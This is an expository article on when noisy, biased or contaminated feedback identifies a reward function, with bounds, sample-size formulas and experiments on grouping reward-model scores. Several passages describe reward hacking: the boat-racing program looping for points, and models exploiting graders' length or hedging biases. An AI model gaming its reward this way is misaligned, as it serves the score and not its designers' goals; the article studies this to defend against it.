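# Identifying reward functions from noisy feedback when the noise is bounded

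## Rewards, feedback and what it means to identify a reward

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers from feedback what its designer wants. A reward function represents those wishes by assigning a number to every possible answer or action, with higher numbers for better ones. For most tasks worth automating, such as replying to a worried patient, nobody can write that function down, so the program has to infer it from evidence such as ratings, comparisons and test results. All such evidence contains errors. People get tired, tests miss bugs, and answer keys leave out correct answers. Sometimes the designer knows a limit on these errors. The question is then whether the limit is tight enough for the feedback to identify the reward function, or whether several different ones would still fit however much feedback arrived.

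The question matters most now for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which get much of their skill at mathematics and programming from training on rewards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe this training as a loop in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The model produces responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model from becoming too different from its starting version.

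Rewards come from several sources. Where a task is easy to check, developers use a verifier, an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of unit tests (short programs that run the model's code and compare the result with the expected one). Where it is hard to check, the traditional method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge many responses and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. The Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using that kind of reward model for its V4 systems. Its engineers explain in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that a language model, the same network that is being trained, now grades the hard-to-check responses against written criteria. This method uses few human judgements, so the errors that matter are increasingly software errors, which can be quite trivial. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may treat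 "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards.

### A rater with a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose a human rater scores answers from 0 to 10. Each answer has a true reward, *r*, which is the value the designer attaches to it. The rater's score is the observed reward, and the difference between the observed and true rewards is noise. The learner is the program that must infer the true rewards, and it receives only the observed ones.

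What counts as noise depends on what the designer intended to reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps. This is a mistake only if the designer cares about the reasoning as well as the final answer.

No data show the true reward directly, so every method of learning it has to assume something about how the reward and the data are connected. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats this point as the basis of the whole subject. In the example, we assume the learner knows that no score is more than one point away from its true value, but doesn't know which scores are wrong, in which direction, or how often.

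### What unlimited data would reveal

A learner faces two obstacles in finding the true reward. The first is that it may have only five scores for an answer, so chance strongly affects what it sees. This obstacle shrinks as scores accumulate, but the second would remain even if the rater kept scoring forever. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the economist Tjalling Koopmans formally separated the two in 1949. Koopmans's approach was to suppose that we know the entire probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and ask what it determines.

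A reward is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions about the noise, it is the only reward that fits the full distribution of the feedback. Estimation is a separate problem, which concerns how many samples the learner needs to get close to the reward. The same definition applies to other forms of feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies whether infinite data on people's choices between pairs of outcomes would determine the reward behind those choices. It may not, even when people choose exactly as the learner assumes.

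The distinction matters in practice because more data can fix a shortage of samples, but, as Manski points out, only better data can solve an identification problem. If a rater gives an answer a 7 every time and the answer's true reward is 6.4, ten thousand more 7s will not reveal the error.

In such a case, the learner has a range of possible rewards. The identified set contains every value of the reward that fits both the full distribution of the feedback and the assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes these values as observationally equivalent, because each could have produced the same distribution of data through some process that the assumptions allow. For the answer that always receives 7 from a rater who is never more than a point off, the identified set runs from 6 to 8. Manski would call this reward partially identified, since the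 set is smaller than the whole scale and larger than a single point. If the noise had no limit, the set would be the whole scale.

Researchers in reward learning often call this the "feasible set". Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward and take the rewards that satisfy all of them. Better data can shrink this set. If a second rater, who is never more than half a point off, always gives the same answer a rating of 8, those ratings alone place the reward between 7.5 and 8.5. Combined with the first rater's range of 6 to 8, they place it between 7.5 and 8.

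The word "full" in the definition matters because using only the average can leave the range too wide. Suppose the first rater gives another answer 6 half the time and 8 the other half. The average is 7, so a learner that kept only the average would again conclude that the reward lies between 6 and 8. But if the true reward were 6.5, every score of 8 would be off by 1.5 points, which exceeds the limit. Only 7 is within one point of both 6 and 8, so this reward is identifiable, and in this case the less consistent scores are more informative. Molinari calls the needlessly wide range an outer region. It contains the identified set and perhaps other values, and analysts use it because it is often much easier to work out.

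### Level, order and best option

A learner may try to identify the level of the reward (its numerical value) for each option, the order of the options from worst to best, or only the best option. The levels determine the order and the order determines the best option, but neither relationship holds in reverse.

Consider first a rater who is generous by the same unknown amount, up to one point, with every answer. The learner cannot recover the levels, but the order of the scores is the true order. Now let the error differ from answer to answer, still within one point, and let the rater score three answers, always giving each the same number:

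| Answer | Score it always receives | Identified set for its true reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 8 to 10 |
| Y | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Z | 4 | 3 to 5 |

X is the best answer, because it is worth at least 8 and neither of the others can be worth more than 6. The learner does not know the exact reward of any answer, or whether Y beats Z, because true rewards of 4.2 for Y and 4.8 for Z fit the scores as well as 5 and 4 do. Knowing that X is best is enough for a developer who wants to show users the best answer. But a developer who has to apply a pass mark of 4.5 cannot tell whether Y passes or whether Z does, and more scores from this rater will not change that.

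Whether feedback is good enough depends on what it is used for. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, a problem therefore consists of some feedback and an application, and each application has its own measure of loss. One application is recovering the reward itself. Others are measuring how strongly someone prefers one course of action to another, and planning, where only the quality of the chosen behaviour counts. Earlier work did not require a unique reward, only that all the candidates be equivalent for the application. Lazzati and Metelli object that this test is all or nothing. If the best two answers might be in either order but can differ by at most a tenth of a point, the feedback fails the test, even though choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

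Current training methods need only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. DeepSeek trained the specialist models behind V4 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a grader adds one point to every response in the group, the subtraction removes it, so uniform generosity does no harm here. A grader who is generous to some responses and strict with others can distort training, because this changes the responses' rewards relative to the average.

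### Zero-mean and biased noise

Noise is zero-mean if, for each option, the errors average to zero. Each option's average score then converges to its true reward, so the learner can identify the reward levels, the order of the options and the best option, even when individual scores are very wrong. Much of the theory of learning from noisy rewards starts from this case, in which noise only increases the number of samples the learner needs.

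Noise is biased if its average is not zero, and the bias may vary from option to option. A rater who favors long answers might add a point to each of them. Averaging more of this rater's scores for a long answer then brings the learner closer to a value that is one point too high. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They note that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward, and that the problem becomes harder when the observed reward is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true one. Their example is a program in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. The score consistently rewarded this, even though the program lost every race.

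Zero-mean noise is a stronger assumption than it looks, because most rating scales have a maximum and a minimum. If the maximum is 10, an answer that deserves 10 can only be rated correctly or too low, so any error lowers its average rating. On a scale with only two values, accept and reject, the correct rating is always the maximum or the minimum, so every error produces bias.

### Kinds of limit

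If the noise may be biased, what the learner can identify depends on what it knows about the extent of the noise. The simplest limit is the one in the example, a bound *B* on the distance between any observed reward and the true one. This bound is convenient, but a single typing error can violate it. Everitt and colleagues considered such a bound and set it aside because all their examples violated it. For example, the boat collected a high observed reward where the true reward was very low.

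A contamination rate, ε, limits how much of the feedback can be bad, but not how bad it can be. If ε is 5 per cent, up to one score in twenty can take any value, whether because of a typing error or sabotage, while the rest come from the process the learner assumes. This model suits a rater who is usually careful.

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of situations in which the observed reward may be wrong. The reward is certain to be correct in some situations and may be wrong in at most *q* of the others. For the rater, this means that the scores are reliable on all but at most two topics, and the learner does not know which ones. Under contamination, an answer with a hundred scores has mostly good ones if the bad scores are spread evenly, whereas here all hundred may be wrong together if the answer is on a bad topic.

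Each of these limits is an assumption, and a tighter limit gives a smaller identified set but is less credible. Manski states this as a law: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned in 1950, in a passage that Molinari quotes, against the temptation to specify a model so that the quantity of interest is identifiable. In the example, the learner knows that X is best because errors stay within one point. With a limit of three points, X might be worth only 6 and Y as much as 8, so Y could be better. A designer who chose the one-point limit just to make the best option identifiable would have learned nothing about the rater.

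### Accepting and rejecting

Many graders only accept or reject an answer. Let the true reward be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. The natural way to bound the noise is to cap both rates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, condense them into one number, Youden's index, which dates from 1950:

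*J* = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

*J* is the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If the grader accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones, *J* is 0.7. A grader that never errs has a *J* of 1. If *J* is zero, the grader accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. If *J* is below zero, it accepts a larger share of bad answers than of good ones.

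*J* also measures how much of the difference between good and bad answers remains in the average feedback. Gupta and Joshi show that if errors depend only on whether the answer is good, the average observed reward is the false-positive rate plus *J* times the true reward. In this example, the average is 0.2 for bad answers and 0.9 for good ones. Both averages are biased, because errors on a two-valued scale can only raise the lower value or lower the higher one. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but good answers still average higher than bad ones, as they do whenever *J* is positive.

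The index *J* does not distinguish between accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones. A grader that accepts every good answer and 30 per cent of bad ones has a *J* of 0.7. A grader that rejects every bad answer and 30 per cent of good ones has the same *J*, but only this second grader's acceptance proves that an answer is good.

### Random and systematic errors

The condition that errors depend only on whether the answer is good is very important. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines errors as random when they meet this condition, so that, given whether the answer is correct, the error is independent of the question and of everything else about the answer. Systematic errors depend on the question and the answer. For instance, a checker might accept wrong numbers close to the right one, or any response that contains a particular word.

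Suppose the rater's false positives depend on length, so that the rater accepts every long bad answer and rejects every short bad one, but still accepts 90 per cent of good answers, whatever their length. If one bad answer in five is long, the false-positive rate is still 20 per cent and *J* is still 0.7. But a long bad answer now has an average observed reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for a good answer, so the observed reward ranks long bad answers above good ones even though *J* is well above zero.

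The figures also change once the feedback is used in training. Egashira and colleagues note that random errors keep the same rates throughout, whereas a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and length is very easy to produce. When 80 per cent of bad answers are long, the false-positive rate is 80 per cent and *J* falls to 0.1. At 95 per cent, *J* is −0.05 and the rater accepts bad answers more often than good ones, even though the rater's habits haven't changed. A 20 per cent bound on the false-positive rate, correct for the first batch of answers, would no longer hold.

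## Telling reward levels apart when each error is limited in size

Suppose an answer deserves either 4 or 7, the learner knows these two levels, and the rater's scores are never more than one point off. The score will be between 3 and 5 if the answer deserves 4, and between 6 and 8 if it deserves 7. These ranges don't overlap, so the learner can identify the right level from a single score. This holds whether the errors are random, biased, or even chosen by a hostile rater, as long as they stay within one point.

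In general, if each error is at most *B* in size, every reading is within *B* of the true level. For two levels Δ apart, the ranges of possible readings are therefore separated by Δ − 2*B*. If Δ is greater than 2*B*, the learner can always identify the level by comparing a single reading with the midpoint of the two levels. If Δ is exactly 2*B*, the ranges touch at the midpoint, and the learner cannot tell the levels apart if the rater always gives that score.

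With more than two levels, the learner rounds each reading to the nearest level, and the test applies to the closest pair. If a rater can be off by a full point, the learner can therefore distinguish at most five levels on a scale from 0 to 10, for example 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. The learner could distinguish all eleven whole numbers only if the rater's errors stayed below half a point.

A learner that knows how far apart the reward levels are can rank answers whose scores are closer together. Suppose two answers deserve 7 and 4 and the rater gives them 6 and 5. If the learner knows only the bound on the errors, it can't tell which answer is better, just as it couldn't rank answers Y and Z in the earlier table. It can trust the order of the scores if it also knows that unequal answers differ by more than two points. Without that knowledge, it needs scores more than 2*B* apart, which are guaranteed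 only when the true gap is more than 4*B*.

### Biased noise and two worlds with the same scores

Now suppose the two possible levels are 4 and 5.5, with errors still within one point. Scores can range from 3 to 5 for the first level and from 4.5 to 6.5 for the second, so a score between 4.5 and 5 could come from either. Whether more scores would help depends on whether the noise can be biased.

If the rater's errors can be consistently biased, two different reward levels can produce identical scores. Suppose an answer deserves 4 and the rater always scores it 0.75 too high, or it deserves 5.5 and the rater always scores it 0.75 too low. The learner sees a score of 4.75 every time in both cases, so no amount of data can tell them apart. The same construction works for any gap Δ up to 2*B*. Raising the lower level by Δ/2 and lowering the higher one by Δ/2 gives the same score, and each error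 is within the bound because Δ/2 is at most *B*.

Statisticians express this with the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. A test can be judged by adding the chance that it answers "high" when the level is low to the chance that it answers "low" when the level is high. Rigollet and Hütter (2023) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *High-Dimensional Statistics* to show that no test can bring this sum below one minus the total variation distance. The test that picks the level under which the data were more probable achieves that minimum.

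When the gap exceeds 2*B*, the distance is 1 and the smallest total error is 0. In the two worlds, the distance is 0 for any number of scores, so the total error is at least 1, which a learner achieves by ignoring the scores and always answering "low". Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, uses the same criterion, where a total of 1 means that no procedure improves on a constant guess.

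The construction describes what a rater within the bound might do, and many raters would be more helpful. If the rater ever gives the answer a 5.2, the learner can rule out a true reward of 4, because an error of 1.2 points would exceed the bound. But the learner has no guarantee of seeing such a score. It can still limit its loss, since choosing the higher-scoring of two answers never loses more than 2*B* of true reward.

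The two worlds are also indistinguishable only if the rater's bias pulls high and low answers towards each other. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has this kind of bias, but one who adds 0.75 to everything does not. To hide a gap of 1.5 points completely, the average error must be 1.5 points higher on the lower level than on the higher one. A designer who can show that the rater's bias varies by less than 1.5 points between the levels has ruled out the worst case, even if individual errors are as large as before.

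### Zero-mean noise and the number of readings

If a rater's errors average to zero, two different reward levels can't produce the same distribution of ratings. A rater who always gives 4.75 to an answer worth 4, for example, is ruled out because the average error is 0.75. Any two levels can therefore be told apart with enough ratings, however small the gap between them. Overlap between their ratings only increases the number of ratings needed.

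The size bound determines how many readings the learner needs. The learner averages *n* readings and chooses the level on the same side of the midpoint, so it errs only if the average is off by at least Δ/2 in the wrong direction. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that if *n* independent readings each lie in a known range of width *w*, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by *h* or more is at most exp(−2*nh*²/*w*²). The same limit applies to falling short by *h* or more. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee is weaker when the range is wider, because *w*² is in the denominator.

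Here the range of the errors has width 2*B* and the relevant *h* is Δ/2. Substituting both gives

chance of choosing the wrong level ≤ exp(−*n*Δ² / 8*B*²)

To keep this chance below a chosen δ, the learner sets the right-hand side to δ and solves for *n*:

*n* ≥ 8*B*² ln(1/δ) / Δ²

With *B* = 1 and δ = 0.05, a gap of half a point requires 96 readings. A gap of a tenth of a point requires about 2,400, because a gap one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many readings.

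These numbers are sufficient for every zero-mean rater within the bound, and most raters need fewer. Rigollet and Hütter note that the variance does not appear in Hoeffding's inequality, so the required number of readings is no lower for a rater whose errors are usually tiny. The inequality also ignores the fact that the ranges of possible readings no longer overlap once the gap exceeds two points. Just above that gap, it still gives six readings, although one is enough.

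The square in the formula is harder to avoid. Suppose the levels are 5 and 5.5 and the rater gives only scores of 4.5 and 6. An answer worth 5 gets the 6 one time in three, and an answer worth 5.5 gets it two times in three. The average score for each answer is correct and no error exceeds one point, but no single score identifies the level, because both levels can produce either score. Taking the majority of 23 readings brings the chance of choosing the wrong level below 5 per cent. If the levels are a tenth of a point apart, a similar rater gives the higher score 47 per cent of the time for the lower level and 53 per cent for the upper one, and the learner needs nearly a thousand readings for the same accuracy.

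Hait proves a general result of this kind for distributions that change smoothly as the true value shifts. How well two values can be told apart depends on the gap between them measured in standard errors, and the standard error shrinks only as 1/√*n*. When the averages follow a bell curve, a gap of one standard error leaves a total error of at least 62 per cent, and getting below 5 per cent takes a gap of four. If the gap shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, the total error of every procedure tends to 100 per cent.

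Real raters' errors often combine random variation with bias, and the formula extends to this case. If individual errors stay within one point and the average error on any answer is at most 0.2, the learner must subtract twice the bias limit from the gap before using the formula. A gap of 0.5 becomes an effective gap of 0.1 and needs about 2,400 readings instead of 96. No number of readings is enough for a gap of 0.4 or less, by the two-worlds argument applied to the averages. A small bias can therefore hinder the learner much more than a good deal of random variation.

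Hoeffding's inequality also requires the errors in different readings to be independent. When language models grade answers on scales such as 1 to 10, their grades vary between readings because of prompt wording and random sampling, according to *ODRPO* (2026). Averaging repeated grades reduces this variation but does not remove any bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent biases in five high-quality reward models, related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), overconfidence, the order of answers and the styles of particular models. A reward model also normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeated readings add no information.

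### Uniform noise and the edges of the range

The learner can do much better if it knows that the noise is uniform, with every error between −*B* and *B* equally likely. If the levels are again 5 and 5.5 and *B* = 1, an answer worth 5 gets scores between 4 and 6, and an answer worth 5.5 gets scores between 4.5 and 6.5. Any score below 4.5 proves that the level is 5, and any score above 6 proves that it is 5.5. Scores between 4.5 and 6 are equally likely under both levels, so they don't help the learner tell the two apart.

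Whichever level is true, a quarter of the readings are conclusive. In general the share is Δ/(2*B*), so the chance that *n* readings are all inconclusive is (1 − Δ/(2*B*))ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 per cent after 11 readings at a gap of 0.5, and after 59 at a gap of 0.1. The number of readings needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, compared with 1/Δ² for averaging.

The table gives the number of readings needed when *B* = 1 and the chance of failure must be at most 5 per cent. The column for zero-mean noise uses Hoeffding's inequality wherever the ranges overlap.

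| Gap between levels | Noise may be biased | Zero-mean noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | no number is enough | 24 | 5 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 96 | 11 |
| 0.1 | no number is enough | 2,397 | 59 |

Failure also takes a different form in the last column. A learner that averages may pick the wrong level with no sign of the error, while one that waits for a conclusive score doesn't pick a level until the score settles which one is right.

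The same advantage appears when the learner has no list of levels and wants to estimate the reward itself. Compton and Valiant (2025), in *Attainability of Two-Point Testing Rates for Finite-Sample Location Estimation*, compare the average with the midrange, the point halfway between the smallest and largest readings. For uniform noise, the average's error shrinks as 1/√*n*. The midrange's error shrinks faster, as 1/*n*, because the distribution stops abruptly at its edges and the extreme readings quickly get very close to them. With 100 readings and *B* = 1, the average is typically off by about 0.05 and the midrange by about 0.01. With 10,000 readings, the figures are about 0.005 and 0.0001.

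This gain depends on the shape of the noise as well as on the bound. A score outside the overlap is conclusive for any noise within the bound, biased or not, but uniform noise also ensures that such scores occur at a known rate. If the errors instead follow a triangular distribution, peaking at zero and becoming steadily rarer towards one point, only one score in eight is conclusive at a gap of 0.5, and one in 200 at a gap of 0.1. The learner then needs 23 and 598 readings, respectively. If the rater's errors never exceed 0.3 but the learner still assumes a bound of one point, no score is conclusive at either gap, and the learner must go back to averaging.

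Control engineers face the same problem when they learn how a machine responds to its controls. Their method, set membership estimation, keeps every value of the unknown quantities that fits all the readings and the noise bound. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) explains that the method itself requires only bounded noise, but proofs that it converges typically also require the noise to come arbitrarily close to both ends of its range with positive probability. The rate of convergence depends on how often it does so. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) proves an error of order 1/*T* after *T* data points, up to logarithmic factors, if the chance of landing within a small distance of the edge is at least proportional to that distance. Uniform noise meets this condition, but triangular noise does not.

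A learner that assumes too large a bound therefore never narrows the reward to a single value, however many scores it collects. If a rater's errors are spread uniformly between -0.8 and 0.8 but the learner assumes a limit of 1, the rewards that fit the scores settle into a range that extends 0.2 on either side of the true value. Assuming too small a bound is worse, because one mistyped score can make the learner certain of the wrong level. The same error would shift an average of 100 scores by only a hundredth of its size.

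Compton and Valiant show that the midrange can become much less accurate when the shape of the noise changes. Suppose half the readings keep their uniform errors and the other half have errors from a bell curve, which has no limit. The error of the midrange now shrinks as 1/√(log *n*), so going from ten thousand readings to a million barely helps. A method given the exact shape still has an error that shrinks as 1/*n*. Compton and Valiant also designed an algorithm that comes close to the best possible rate without being given the shape, provided that the noise is a mixture of a few symmetric, log-concave distributions with the same centre. That family includes the uniform, triangular and bell-shaped cases. They also prove that no algorithm can do this for every symmetric distribution with a single peak, so the learner still needs some assumptions about the shape.

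### Equally good answers with different scores

A grader that passes the 2*B* test ranks every pair of unequal answers correctly, but Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that this isn't enough for training. Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a reward model that gives each of them a different score implies differences in quality that don't exist.

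The model has evenly spaced levels of true reward. The observed reward is the true one plus noise smaller in size than half the spacing, which is the 2*B* test again. If two answers have different true rewards, those rewards are at least one spacing apart. Their errors together can close the gap by less than one spacing, so the better answer always scores higher. The scores of two equally good answers differ only by their errors, so they almost never match if the errors vary continuously.

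A natural response is to treat small differences as ties. Let *t* be the tolerance, as a fraction of the spacing, below which two scores count as equal. Viswanathan and colleagues define discriminative ability as the chance that a better answer beats a worse one by more than *t*, and specificity as the chance that two equally good answers come within *t* of each other. For uniform noise that fills the whole permitted range, and for neighbouring levels, they derive

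discriminative ability = 1 − *t*²/2

specificity = *t*(2 − *t*)

Discriminative ability and specificity both depend on the difference between two independent uniform errors, which has a triangular distribution. With no tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. A tolerance of a tenth of the spacing keeps discriminative ability at 99.5 per cent but raises specificity to only 19 per cent. Among tolerances applied to the raw scores, *t* = 2/3 gives the highest average of the two measures, 5/6, with discriminative ability at 7/9 and specificity at 8/9.

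Grouping the scores into levels makes both measures perfect. If there are two levels, a threshold at their midpoint separates every good answer from every bad one, and each score can be replaced by its side of the threshold. A tolerance fails because it uses only the difference between two scores. The scores of two equally good answers may differ by almost the full spacing between levels, and the scores of two unequal answers may be almost the same. The threshold works because each score's position is still enough to identify its level.

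The result weakens when the noise is unbounded. Viswanathan and colleagues repeat the analysis for bell-shaped noise and prove that a midpoint threshold still gives a higher average of the two measures than raw scores do, at every tolerance below one spacing, but the threshold now loses some discriminative ability. If the spacing is twice the standard deviation of the noise, raw scores with no tolerance put 92 per cent of unequal pairs in the right order, while the threshold correctly separates only 71 per cent. Most of the remaining pairs become ties, and the share in the wrong order falls from 8 per cent to under 3. Whether the threshold is preferable depends on how much harm a false tie does compared with a false difference, and weighting the two measures equally presupposes an answer.

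### Training on grouped scores

False differences matter in training because methods such as GRPO reward a response for scoring above its group's average. If all the responses in a group are equally good, training rewards only noise. GRPO commonly also divides by the spread of the scores, which magnifies small differences when there are no large ones. A reward model's errors are largely systematic, such as overrating a certain style, so the language model can learn to exploit them.

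In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the groups. They run the reward model four times on each response, each time switching off a random 2 per cent of its units, and use the variation between runs to measure uncertainty. They then group the responses so that any two in the same group probably have rewards within a chosen distance of each other, and give each group a whole number according to its rank. The procedure lengthened training by about 15 per cent.

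They tested it on four reward models, using the RewardBench 2 prompts that have several right answers. Each table cell gives the percentage for raw scores, then for grouped scores. Two scores count as tied if they differ by at most a tenth of the spread of scores for the prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
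| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average of the first two measures rose for all four models, as the theory predicts, but the benchmark's own score fell for all four. That score depends largely on whether every right answer to a prompt ranks above every wrong one, so a single right answer grouped with a wrong one makes the prompt fail. For Skywork V1, the share of prompts that passed fell from 99 to 74.5 per cent.

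Real errors often exceed the theory's bound. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1 scored the answer Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, so no threshold can separate the two correct answers from the wrong one.

The training experiments test more directly whether grouping helps. In the first, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In most of its training pairs, only one response followed the instructions, but in 10 or 20 per cent of pairs both were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model, on the resulting rewards. With the 20 per cent mixture and raw scores, the model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as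 it filled its answers with hedges. Grouped scores largely prevented this. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with the 10 per cent mixture but failed badly with the 20 per cent one.

The second experiment used the four existing reward models, two strengths of the penalty for departing from the starting model, and three tests covering mathematics and instruction following, for a total of 24 comparisons. Each setting had three training runs. Grouped scores were better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and in the other fourteen the difference was within the variation between runs. In one of those fourteen, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average score on the mathematics test MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run collapsed. The collapse also increased the variation between runs so much that this drop fell within it.

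On MATH, grouping helped mostly by preventing training from making the model worse. The starting model scored 47.2. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores with the stronger penalty lowered this to 20.8, while training on grouped scores lowered it only to 45.1. With Skywork V1, raw scores already raised the result to 51.9, and grouping added less than a point. All of these runs used one small language model and one training algorithm, so they are better evidence that false differences can harm training than that this way of grouping is the best fix.

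## Telling options apart when a limited share of feedback is corrupted

A learner may be able to bound how often errors occur even if it cannot bound their size. The contamination rate ε is the probability that a reading is corrupted. In the model Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each reading is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise arbitrary. If *P* is the distribution of an option's genuine readings and *G* is that of the corrupted ones, the learner sees readings from the mixture (1 − ε)*P* + ε*G*. It knows ε, or an upper bound on it, but nothing about *G*.

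### Rewards between 0 and 1

Suppose every reading, genuine or corrupted, lies between 0 and 1, and the true reward is the mean μ of the genuine readings. If the corrupted readings have mean *g*, the observed mean after unlimited readings is

*m* = (1 − ε)μ + ε*g*

The learner knows *m* and ε, but *g* could be anything from 0 to 1. Solving for μ at these two extremes gives

(*m* − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ μ ≤ *m*/(1 − ε)

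With ε = 0.1 and an observed mean of 0.6, the true mean lies between 0.56 and 0.67. The interval is ε/(1 − ε) wide, or 0.11 here.

Two options closer together than ε/(1 − ε) may be indistinguishable. Suppose a grader's genuine verdicts accept one model's answers 50 per cent of the time and another's 60 per cent, and 10 per cent of the verdicts on each model are corrupted. If the corrupted verdicts accept the first model's answers every time and the second's 10 per cent of the time, both models have an observed acceptance rate of 55 per cent. The mean fully determines a distribution over 0 and 1, so nothing else in the data can distinguish the models. This is the two-worlds construction with rare errors in place of small ones. When the true gap is larger than ε/(1 − ε), the better option always has the higher observed mean.

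For scores that can take many values, the full distribution may give tighter bounds on the true mean than the observed mean alone. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) gives the exact limits. The lowest possible true mean is the mean of the observed readings after removing the top ε share, and the highest is their mean after removing the bottom ε share. If ε = 0.1 and the observed scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the true mean must lie between 0.59 and 0.61, while the formula based only on the observed mean *m* gives 0.56 to 0.67. The published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995), is the standard reference for such bounds.

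These limits assume that the chance of corruption doesn't depend on the genuine reading, which Horowitz and Manski call contaminated sampling. In corrupted sampling, it can depend on the reading, so errors may fall mainly on low readings, for example. The true mean of a 0-or-1 reward can then be anywhere within ε of the observed mean, and two options whose true means differ by up to 2ε can look the same.

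Both thresholds come from one test, based on the total variation distance between two candidate distributions for the genuine readings. Contamination can make the two distributions produce identical data if and only if this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). If corruption can target particular readings, the threshold is 2ε. For 0-or-1 rewards, the distance is the gap between the means.

### Why the median is safer than the mean

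The possible error in an observed mean grows with the range of the readings. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) gives the example of a survey of academic salaries, which might range from zero to a million dollars. If one answer in ten is corrupted, the mean can be off by about $100,000, more than most real differences between departments. If the readings are unbounded, corrupting any positive share of them can move the observed mean to any value.

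Horowitz and Manski's trimming rule still gives finite bounds once the data have been collected, but they may be too wide to use. Suppose nine scores in ten are spread evenly between 40 and 60 and the rest are all one million. With ε = 0.1, the true mean could be as low as 50, if the huge scores are all corrupted, or as high as about 111,000, if they are all genuine. Under corrupted sampling, there are no finite bounds.

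The median is harder to move. Corrupted readings raise it the most when they all lie above it. The observed median is then the point *x* at which (1 − ε)*F*(*x*) = 1/2, where *F*(*x*) is the share of genuine readings below *x*. It can therefore rise to the point where *F*(*x*) = 1/(2(1 − ε)) but no further, however extreme the corrupted readings are. With ε = 0.1, the observed median must lie between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the genuine readings.

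A learner has to work backwards from the observed data to the true median. By Horowitz and Manski's formulas, the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed readings when ε = 0.1, or between the 40th and 60th under corrupted sampling. Horowitz and Manski applied the method to US household incomes for 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in up to 12.1 per cent of the figures because some households weren't interviewed or gave incomplete answers. If those households had the same spread of incomes as the others, the median was between $25,482 and $33,026. If their incomes could have been anything, it was between $21,954 and $37,273.

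### Three adversaries

Altschuler and colleagues study a form of best-arm identification, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms"), receives a reading from it, and must eventually name the best one. They define the best option as the one whose genuine readings have the highest median.

They consider three adversaries, each of which corrupts a share ε of readings. An oblivious adversary chooses the distributions of the corrupted readings in advance. A prescient adversary chooses the corrupted values knowing every genuine reading, past and future, and which readings will be corrupted. Neither of these two controls which readings are corrupted. A malicious adversary does, so it can corrupt low readings more often than high ones, as long as the overall rate stays at ε.

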